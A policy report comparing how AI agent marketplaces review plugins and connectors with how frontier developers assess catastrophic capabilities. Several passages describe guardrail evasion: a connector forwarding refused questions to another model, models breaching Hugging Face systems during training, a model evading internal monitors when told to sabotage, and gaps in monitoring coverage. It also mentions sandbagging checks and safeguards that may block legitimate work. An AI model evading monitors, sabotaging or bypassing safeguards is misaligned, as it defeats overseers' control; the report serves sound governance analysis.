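# Why agent marketplaces vet for security and content harms rather than catastrophic capabilities

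## What marketplaces review and what frontier safety frameworks test

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps by using tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a laboratory instrument. Outside developers build many of these tools and offer them through marketplaces, which are stores, directories or registries where users find and install listings. A listing may be an agent, a tool, a skill (a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a task), a plugin that bundles several of these, or an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

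Marketplaces publish review criteria that a listing must meet to be accepted and to stay listed. Most of these criteria concern data handling, malicious code, honest descriptions and banned content. Developers of the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from those models. The frameworks deal with catastrophic capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass death, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each have both a marketplace and a framework, and their review criteria overlap very little with their frameworks.

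### A listing on its way to a user

Suppose a small company builds an MCP server for biologists with three tools. One searches a database of published papers, one returns the methods section of a chosen paper, and one saves papers to the user's reading list. The company follows the process Anthropic lays out for its Connectors Directory, where "connector" means an MCP server that Claude can use.

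The developer pastes the server's web address into a portal, which loads the list of tools from the running server. The developer then writes a public description, names the main use cases, gives company details and explains how users sign in. On a data handling page, the developer states whether the underlying database belongs to the company, a partner who has given permission or an unrelated third party, and whether the server handles personal health data. The developer also confirms having run every tool and ticks seven policy acknowledgments, covering topics such as financial transactions, prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions to the model) and the collection of conversation data. None of the ten steps requires source code, and the program itself stays on the company's machines. Anthropic sees only the tool names, descriptions and annotations, plus the developer's own answers.

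Anthropic then scans the submission automatically for policy compliance and by default lists it with a "Community" label. A person also reviews some submissions. Listings that look especially useful may move on to a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers test that each tool works. A reviewer emails the developer to ask for test access only at this stage. The directory policy requires every developer to provide a test account with sample data, but a Community listing can evidently go live without anyone at Anthropic having logged in.

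The literature server could fail Anthropic's review in several ways. Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing, so the server's search and save functions must be separate. It also rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with the model's use of other tools, or do not match what the tool does. Actual rejections can be just as mundane. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that listed two problems: the tool's annotations did not appear to match its behaviour, and the developer's name did not match the verified name on the account.

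When everything works as described, the methods tool returns a protocol for growing a dangerous virus promptly and without errors if a published paper contains one, and so counts as a good tool by the standard of functional quality.

OpenAI's process works differently. Under its *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer uploads a ZIP file, so the checks can cover the full text of any skill inside it. For an MCP server, OpenAI connects to the web address and scans the tools, much as Anthropic does. Reviewers of a plugin with a server get a test account where sign-in is needed, five prompts with expected results, and three cases in which the plugin should decline to act. OpenAI's three examples, for an imaginary note-taking plugin, are requests to transfer $100, to delete all notes, and to show notes from a workspace the user cannot access. All three test whether the plugin stays within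 its intended function. A developer of a biology tool could add a case about pathogens, but the instructions do not call for one.

The biologist who finds the listing sees its label, its description, a link to a privacy policy and, when signing in, the permissions that the server requests. The label offers limited assurance, because Anthropic cautions that verification "isn't a security audit" and the developer can change the tools afterwards. To catch such changes, OpenAI rescans published servers every day and holds back any that its checks flag. Anthropic reserves the right to remove any listing at any time and for any reason, but a user who knows the server's address can still add it to Claude by hand, without any review.

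The biologist then asks why a certain cell line takes up a viral vector so poorly and which reagents other groups have used. The model receives this question with the tool descriptions and makes its first call, sending a search phrase to the server, which returns a list of papers. The model then calls the methods tool for two of them and writes an answer from the returned text. Both tools are annotated as read-only, so they can run without the user approving each call.

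The company behind the server receives a search phrase and two paper identifiers, but not the conversation, and the directory's rules forbid it to seek out chat history or uploaded files. This protects privacy, but it leaves the company little way to tell a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm. The reviewer finished work before the call took place. The model's developer is the only party whose systems handle the prompt, the calls, the returned text and the answer together, so anyone trying to recognise a dangerous project from its context would have to look there.

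Anthropic runs its own directory and also develops the model, but elsewhere the marketplace and the developer may be different companies, since a marketplace can serve many models. The literature server would also work with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In that case, it's possible that no company sees the exchange.

### A model on its way to release

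Checks on a model have a different starting point from marketplace reviews. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, April version), a fairly complete example, starts with threat models, which are detailed accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. They cover who the attacker is, what that person lacks, and at which step the model would help. The framework derives capability thresholds from these accounts, which are levels of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce that risk.

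For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the resources otherwise available. A model reaches the threshold if, in the reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's model is equally helpful. The company considers rivals' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 after its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give this kind of uplift to people with basic scientific training who were trying to develop such weapons.

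Some evaluations are written tests. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, gave a pre-release OpenAI model a set of questions on virology methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The model scored 52.0%, and SecureBio found that none of the human experts who took the test had scored higher. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the practice of eight laboratories and found that models quickly reach the top of the public benchmarks, with uncertain implications for real biological risk.

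A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Frameworks therefore call for elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do during a test. Much of this work is building a good scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to plan and repeat steps. Google DeepMind says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model as well as the model alone. It also sets an alert threshold below the critical level to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

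If a model reaches a critical level, the company develops safeguards: training the model to refuse, monitoring use, suspending accounts, detecting attempts to trick the model, and verifying users. It tests how well these hold up and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to agree before the company releases the model externally. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the same process for a single model. Its chapter on weapons covers threat modelling, threshold assessments and independent outside testing, and includes a check on whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. Companies can also release a model in stages. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google gave the model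 first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders.

Other developers use slightly different categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities at two levels, High and Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting that text by August 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. In each case, the developer assesses a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines frontier capability assessments as procedures that developers conduct on frontier models.

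A marketplace therefore reviews a listing and takes the model as given, while a developer using a safety framework assesses the model and either takes the tools as given or imagines them. This report calls the marketplace's checks on what users attach to a model the "platform layer" and the developer's tests and safeguards on the model itself the "model layer".

Frontier model developers do consider tools when they assess a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro considered how much the model could cut the cost of a cyberattack "if integrated into an AI system". In September 2026, when OpenAI first placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity, its *Path to Astra* described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". But testers choose those tools before release, based on what they expect people to build. Google DeepMind's rules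 for repeating a full assessment consider whether a later version of the model has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. A new marketplace listing is not a trigger, though the company could learn of one through the post-release monitoring in its framework.

### Forbidding, screening and measuring

Marketplaces prohibit helping with a biological weapon through incorporation by reference, in which one document makes the terms of another part of its own. Model developers publish usage policies that prohibit using their models for weapons development. Anthropic's directory policy opens by requiring that software not violate the company's usage policy or facilitate its violation, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* contain a nearly identical clause. The ban on facilitating weapons work therefore applies to the literature server from the day its developer submits it, even though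 no criterion written for the directory mentions pathogens.

How much that ban achieves depends on what the marketplace does about it. A one-sentence ban gives the marketplace grounds to refuse or remove a listing, and it may deter a developer who has something to lose, but it provides no information about any particular tool.

Screening means examining the listing for signs of the forbidden use. A scan of names and descriptions would probably stop a tool advertised as a planner for making viruses more transmissible. The literature server shows no such signs, because its description is accurate, its purpose is ordinary, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker would use the same search function. Better screening would not help much, because the harmful part of the project would be in the user's prompts, which the reviewer never sees.

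Suppose a task stands in for a step towards serious harm. Let *a* be the chance that a person completes it with books, colleagues and search engines but no generative AI, *b* the chance with the model added, and *c* the chance with both the model and the listing. The model's uplift is *b* − *a*, and the listing adds *c* − *b*. To estimate *c* − *b*, someone would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without the literature server and compare the results. Neither Anthropic's published review steps nor OpenAI's include such a comparison. Testing under a frontier safety framework provides part of it, since a test with a good scaffold approximates *c* for the tools the testers thought of.

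For the literature server, *c* − *b* may well be close to zero, because the papers are public and a model that can already search the web would find most of them. Careful trials of every such listing would take up experts' time and almost always show a difference near zero, which is a fair reason for marketplaces not to run them. That reason is weaker for a listing that lets the model do something it otherwise couldn't, such as run a specialised biological design program or operate laboratory equipment.

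The questions to settle are how large *c* − *b* can become for the listings that marketplaces accept, and whether developers' own tests already allow for it. If they do, a marketplace that forbids and screens but does not measure capabilities is leaving that work to the developers, who are better placed to do it. If they do not, a model could stay below a capability threshold in its safety report and cross it in use, and the developer's monitoring after release would be the main chance to detect this.

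## OpenAI: plugin rules beside its catastrophic-risk tiers

OpenAI runs a plugin directory and assesses how dangerous its own models are, so any link between its plugin rules and catastrophic capabilities should be easy to find in its documents. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and let users connect plugins to it. The release was an obvious time to address catastrophic capabilities in the plugin rules, if OpenAI wanted to.

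### Plugin rules by the harm they address

OpenAI applies one set of guidelines to every plugin in the directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, its coding agent. The guidelines consist of fundamentals for all plugins, requirements for plugins with an MCP server, and a short passage on skills. The table regroups the main rules by the harm they appear to address, though some would fit in more than one row.

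| Harm | Rules |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Collect only the data the plugin needs; publish a privacy policy; no payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers or passwords; no reconstruction of the chat log |
| Actions the user did not want | Label tools that write or delete; no hidden side effects; stay within the task the user authorised |
| Manipulation of the model | No text in names or descriptions that overrides safeguards, seeks secrets or conceals behaviour; no generic executors that hide operations from review; automatic scanning of skills |
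| Fraud and financial loss | Verified developers only; no money transfers, investment trades, forged documents or deceptive billing |
| Content unsuitable for minors | Suit a general audience that includes users aged 13 to 17; do not target children under 13; no adult content, gambling or tobacco |
| Dangerous or illegal goods | No weapons, explosives, illegal drugs, malware or covert surveillance devices |
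| Harm to other businesses | No copycat designs, unauthorised scraping, or steering of the model away from rival plugins |
| Poor service | No demos or unfinished plugins; no advertising; clear error messages |
| Anything the usage policies prohibit | Do not engage in it or facilitate it |

The data rules are the most detailed. OpenAI bans plugins from collecting the four categories of restricted data, even if the user consents. It allows them to collect other data that local law treats as sensitive if the plugin strictly needs it, the user has given legally adequate consent, and the developer prominently discloses the practice. Tools may not ask for GPS coordinates, and their responses may not include session identifiers or timestamps that the user's request doesn't require.

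One privacy rule probably makes misuse harder to detect. Developers are not allowed to track query patterns unless they disclose the tracking, keep it narrow and give users meaningful control over it. If the company behind the literature server wanted to watch for someone repeatedly searching for ways to make a virus spread more easily, it would have to tell users about the tracking and let them influence it, which would warn the people it was looking for.

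Developers must also label each tool with three true-or-false annotations. A read-only tool retrieves or computes something without changing its environment. A destructive tool can delete, overwrite, cancel or irreversibly send something. An open-world tool deals with public or open-ended entities, such as the web. Developers can mark this last annotation false for a tool confined to one private account or catalogue. The annotations inform the safeguards in ChatGPT and Codex, but they don't replace a user's confirmation of an irreversible step.

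A tool that takes a protein sequence and returns a redesigned one only computes, so its developer would correctly label it read-only and not destructive, and could probably label it closed-world as well. That is the mildest combination of labels available, milder than the one for a tool that deletes a calendar entry. The annotations describe what a tool does to accounts, files and outside services, but not what a person could do with the result.

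The ban on generic executors comes closer to a check on capabilities. Some servers give a model one tool that looks up available operations and another that runs whichever operation the model selects. A reviewer who sees only these two tools learns little about the operations behind them, which can number in the hundreds. OpenAI therefore requires developers to expose each operation separately, with its own description, inputs and annotations. A company that connects laboratory robots to ChatGPT would have to list the dispensing, heating and sequencing steps individually. This gives OpenAI a list of what the plugin lets a model do, which any assessment of added capability would have to start from. Under its guidelines, OpenAI uses the list more narrowly, to check that each description matches the tool's behaviour.

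The guidelines cover skills much more briefly. OpenAI scans skills automatically and requires them to comply with its security, privacy and usage policies, but the guidelines don't describe what the scan looks for. A skill can contain a complete written method for a difficult task, so it could add more to a model's abilities than a search tool would for some kinds of know-how.

OpenAI verifies the identity of a plugin's developer, whether a person or an organisation, and, where relevant, the developer's link to the business whose name the plugin carries. This discourages impersonation and gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't vet the people who will use the plugin.

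### Weapons and malware in the rules

The commerce section of the guidelines includes weapons and malware in a list of prohibited goods. The entry on weapons covers firearms, ammunition, explosives, fireworks, bomb-making materials, crossbows where they are illegal, pepper spray and stun guns. Another entry covers malware, ransomware, keyloggers and stalkerware, along with hidden cameras and trackers. Most of the list would suit an online shop's policy on prohibited goods. It does not mention pathogens, toxins, precursors for chemical weapons or laboratory equipment.

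The rule covers more than sales. Plugins may not "sell, promote, facilitate, or meaningfully enable" the listed goods and services, so a plugin that writes ransomware for its users would break it even if it were free. Tools with legitimate uses are harder to judge. Attackers and defenders both use disassemblers, which turn compiled software back into readable instructions, and a disassembler isn't malware in any ordinary sense.

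The plugin rules cover biological weapons only through OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company enforces those policies against users. The policies prohibit malicious biological, chemical and cyber activity, and OpenAI may also act on dual-use work when an account shows signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. It can add monitoring, restrict the account's access to frontier capabilities, or suspend the account. A plugin reviewer could apply the same prohibition, but signs of intent and escalation appear only once people are using the plugin.

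### Risk categories and tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a much smaller set of harms. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria in 2025. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological capabilities in a separate group for further research, partly because it cannot fully study weapons development outside a classified setting.

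The framework rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at that level. At the Critical level, where a capability poses a qualitatively new threat with no ready precedent, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The dollar figure is at most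 a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework.

For cyber offence and CBRN threats, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known attack methods | Substantial uplift to small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help; or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
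| CBRN | Little advantage over search engines, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat when connected to tools and equipment |

Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, in places word for word. The lower damage figure thus widened the legal definition of the risk without lowering the level of ability a model needs to enter the upper tiers. OpenAI has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. It has tiers for loss of control but calls most of them exploratory.

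OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 of the CBRN scale include finding relevant scientific literature and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The literature server's two read-only tools do roughly this, so someone who applied the tiers to listings would not find them alarming. Tier 2 begins with help that resembles talking directly with an expert, such as accurate troubleshooting that a non-specialist would struggle to get from manuals or the open internet. A search tool alone doesn't provide that, but a model that reads the retrieved papers and diagnoses a failed experiment might.

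### How the thresholds count tools

Tools are part of both top tiers. The cyber threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", and the CBRN threshold allows for a model connected to laboratory equipment. Both are closer to *c* in the literature-server example, with the tools attached, than to *b*, the model by itself. When OpenAI restated the cyber threshold in August and September 2026, it left out "tool-augmented", but its plain-language explanation still referred to the right tools and access.

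OpenAI also tries to include tools in its measurements. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a capable attacker could extract. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, because scaffolds keep improving. The system card repeats this point for Astra and adds that longer runs, more fine-tuning or new forms of scaffolding could bring out behaviour that the tests missed. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to leaving "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure for them. It has sometimes left a kind of margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

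The Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment for every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, for any agentic system that substantially extends the capability frontier, and for any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature. A single new plugin would prompt an assessment only if someone noticed that it was significant enough to meet one of these conditions. OpenAI also commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. Under European rules, OpenAI would also update its report on a model if integrations into its systems materially raised the risk.

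Astra's biological tests give some idea of which tools the testers had in mind. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risk after it passed the indicative thresholds on three of four evaluations, which consisted of questions about laboratory troubleshooting or tacit knowledge. To check for Critical capability, OpenAI used four prediction tasks, and Astra missed the threshold on all of them. In one, it had a Python environment and web search while it predicted how well variants of a viral shell would package, and it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. In another, it had sequence-analysis tools and specialised biological models to forecast mutations in a virus that infects bacteria.

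All four tasks concern biological prediction and design. None tests whether a model connected to equipment could complete a synthesis cycle without a person, although the Critical threshold includes that case. OpenAI has discussed laboratory automation with outside experts as one of the bottlenecks it needs to understand before a model reaches Critical. For now, its conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology is based on evidence about design, which is less informative about what the model could do with a well-equipped automated laboratory.

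### The Astra cyber assessment

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI first announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that evaluations over the preceding days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI moved work with Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

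Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and evaluation. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Inside the company, then, OpenAI treated access to tools as a reason for closer monitoring and sometimes withdrew it.

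On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But the model had probably seen some of these flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

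The more persuasive evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, and common research tools such as debuggers and disassemblers. The model ran in the standard Codex scaffold with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a similar test on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

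Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got somewhat different results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. Irregular may have chosen harder targets. It also worked without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access and dozens of subagents. If that accounts for part of the difference, the verdict on a model near the threshold can depend on the tools and access testers give it.

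OpenAI's expert tests used ordinary tools. A plugin with a debugger or disassembler would break no directory rule if its developer described it accurately, and most people who installed it would be programmers. The system card gives no results for the same tasks without these tools, so their contribution is unknown, though it may well have been small compared with the model's own skill.

OpenAI's handling of Astra did not quite follow the sequence in the Preparedness Framework. In 2025 the company expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it was still planning that revision, and in September it judged Astra by the existing thresholds. Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It paused some of the work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, then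 restarted the large training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Whether this counts as the required halt depends on when one thinks Astra reached Critical and on whether controls OpenAI devised within a few weeks meet the Critical standard.

### Plugins after Astra's release

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI decided to limit who could use the model's strongest cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. The general release moved faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported on September 4 that a limited set of organisations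 already had Astra and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days.

The same plugin can therefore contribute to very different results depending on the account that uses it. A plugin reviewer can't know whether the next user will be a verified defender or someone whose access OpenAI has already restricted.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra recognizes that someone could build a harmful operation out of steps that would each be allowed alone, and could spread those steps over several accounts, sessions, tools or products. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns. Its worst cases are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with losses in the billions of dollars. A review of one plugin at a time would miss such a combination of steps, even if the reviewer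 were an expert in offensive security.

The company relies on monitoring instead. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model assesses whether a response is dangerous enough to block. A separate system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for behaviour the user did not authorise, and can pause or end a task. It runs whenever the model uses tools in ChatGPT, Codex or the Responses API, which developers use to build their own agents. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

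Monitoring also has limits. The system that reads Astra's reasoning runs alongside the agent, so the agent can take a harmful action before the system intervenes. The system also cannot link some Responses API requests into a complete sequence, so it cannot pause those conversations automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage, though the company also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.

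The plugin rules do not appear to have changed to match. When the directory opened to outside developers, OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) told them to follow the usage policies, make their apps suitable for all audiences, respect other companies' terms, publish a privacy policy and request only necessary information. The guidelines in place after Astra's release cover the same ground in more detail and mention neither Astra nor any capability tier. These guidelines are undated, so OpenAI could have reworded a rule around the time of the release, but its release documents describe many new safeguards for the model and no new condition for plugins.

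OpenAI tested Astra with plugins before the release. It took conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, connected the model to plugin services, and checked whether its actions stayed safe. Astra recognised potential harm in agentic requests better than earlier models did. The test provides useful evidence about how the model behaves when it has access to plugins, but it did not measure how much more a determined user could achieve with a plugin than without one.

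The launch of "dots" on September 29 raised a similar question about OpenAI's own scaffolding. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra, each with a cloud computer, a browser and connected tools, and they can delegate work to subagents. OpenAI tested them extensively for manipulation and unauthorised actions. In one trial it sent them 16,600 malicious emails among 50,000 messages, and none of the attacks succeeded. For dangerous capabilities, however, the appendix on dots refers back to Astra's existing ratings. A new test could not have raised the cybersecurity rating, because Astra was already at Critical. In biology Astra was rated High, one level below a threshold that covers models connected to tools and equipment, but the appendix reports no new biological test.

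## Anthropic: directory policy beside the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic also keeps its rules for listings separate from its policy on catastrophic risk. To stop people using its strongest models for biological weapons or cyberattacks, it runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a model's traffic and can block a response. On some models, these classifiers also check what connectors send back, so a directory rule on dangerous biology would add less at Anthropic than at a company whose safeguards check only the user's messages. The size of that difference depends on what the classifiers catch.

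### The rules that bear on harm

Anthropic's Software Directory Policy applies to connectors, skills, plugins and other software. Its opening clause makes listings subject to the usage policy's ban on weapons work, Anthropic's extra requirements for high-risk uses, and the company's limits on the countries it serves.

In the next clause, which is the closest to the model's own safeguards, Anthropic forbids software that evades Claude's safety guardrails, system instructions or sandbox, or that helps users get around them. A connector that sent Claude's refused questions to an open-weight model and returned the answers would appear to break this rule, even if its code were clean and its description honest. If the description were dishonest, Anthropic would have trouble detecting the violation, because the forwarding would happen on the developer's own servers.

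Anthropic lets developers collect only the data their software needs and rules out extra conversation data "even for logging purposes". If the company behind the literature server added a field requiring the model to explain why the user wanted each paper, it would probably be collecting more than the search requires, even if it aimed to spot people planning harm.

Anthropic bans hidden instructions and also forbids developers to direct Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from an outside source while it works. Without this second rule, a developer could submit a harmless skill that directed Claude to follow the instructions on a web page, then rewrite the page after Anthropic approved the skill.

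Both rules cover text that tells Claude how to behave. A virus protocol returned by the literature server contains instructions for a person, so neither rule applies. The rules protect the user from a developer who wants to take control of the model, but they do little to stop a user from deliberately misusing a tool that works as intended.

Anthropic labels connectors Verified or Community. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as a Verified connector's tools with the same permissions. Anthropic shows a reminder before the user connects a Community connector and withholds some display features from it, such as embedded websites.

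Anthropic automatically selects listings for the Verified label's functional test based on how useful they look to Claude's users. This makes sense for a quality mark, but a specialised tool for pathogen research with a few hundred users might never be selected, and if it were, the test would mainly check that the tool worked.

### Capabilities Anthropic refuses to list

Anthropic excludes some kinds of software regardless of their quality or purpose. Unless it has agreed otherwise in writing, it does not accept software that transfers money, cryptocurrency or other assets, or that carries out financial transactions for users. It also refuses software that uses AI models to generate images, video or audio, and software that serves advertisements.

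The first two bans exclude connectors based on what they can do. A connector that pays a charity's invoices is banned just as one built for a fraudster is, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess what users intend or measure how much the tool adds to what the model can do. Anthropic can make finer distinctions when a broad ban would exclude too much. For example, it accepts design tools that use AI to produce slides, diagrams or logos, provided the developer doesn't offer image generation as a primary service.

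Anthropic could use the same method for software that designs viral proteins or operates a DNA synthesiser. The policy doesn't explain why it covers payments and generated media instead. One likely reason is that both cause frequent, visible trouble. A mistaken payment angers a customer within days, and a fake video can quickly lead to a legal dispute. A biology connector might serve thousands of researchers without incident before one person misused it.

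A biology ban would also be harder to write. Drug developers sometimes need dangerous substances. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure medicine that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A rule against tools that handle toxins would have covered that work. Anthropic has to draw similar lines for its classifiers, but a classifier can judge each request separately, while a directory has to accept or reject the whole tool. That difference explains the lack of a directory rule better than the difficulty of writing one. A ban would also be easy to avoid, since users can add an unlisted connector by hand.

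### Four thresholds for catastrophic risk

The harms in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are far larger. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic attaches no number of deaths or dollars to the term. The policy sets four thresholds and lists Anthropic's own planned response to each. One threshold concerns misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions.

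| Threshold | Ability or use | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its present protections: classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, attack testing, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls |
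| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model replaces scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to create a weapon with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection of the most worrying threats |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
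| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment and improve its attack testing |

The two weapons thresholds don't mention tools, whereas OpenAI's highest biological tier explicitly includes a model connected to laboratory equipment. But Anthropic also recommends that developers make a strong argument that "product surfaces" will not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and Claude with a connector attached is presumably such a surface. Anyone who applied that standard literally would have to estimate *c*, what a person can achieve with both the model and the listing, as well as *b*, what the person can achieve with the model alone.

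What people connect to a model matters even more for the misalignment threshold. A moderately capable model can reach this threshold if an organisation depends on it and gives it access to sensitive systems, for example through connectors. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors, and later in governments and other high-stakes settings. Reviewers vetting a connector for the directory would not know which organisations were about to install it.

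When the policy's recommendations mention third-party applications, they treat them as a way someone could steal a model's weights (its numerical parameters). Anthropic suggests that developers control applications and software updates centrally to make such theft harder. New connectors do not trigger a new assessment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds certain new risks in one it uses internally.

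The commitments have also become more conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before the next level of capability. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still plans unconditionally to maintain its classifiers and related protections, the part most relevant to connectors.

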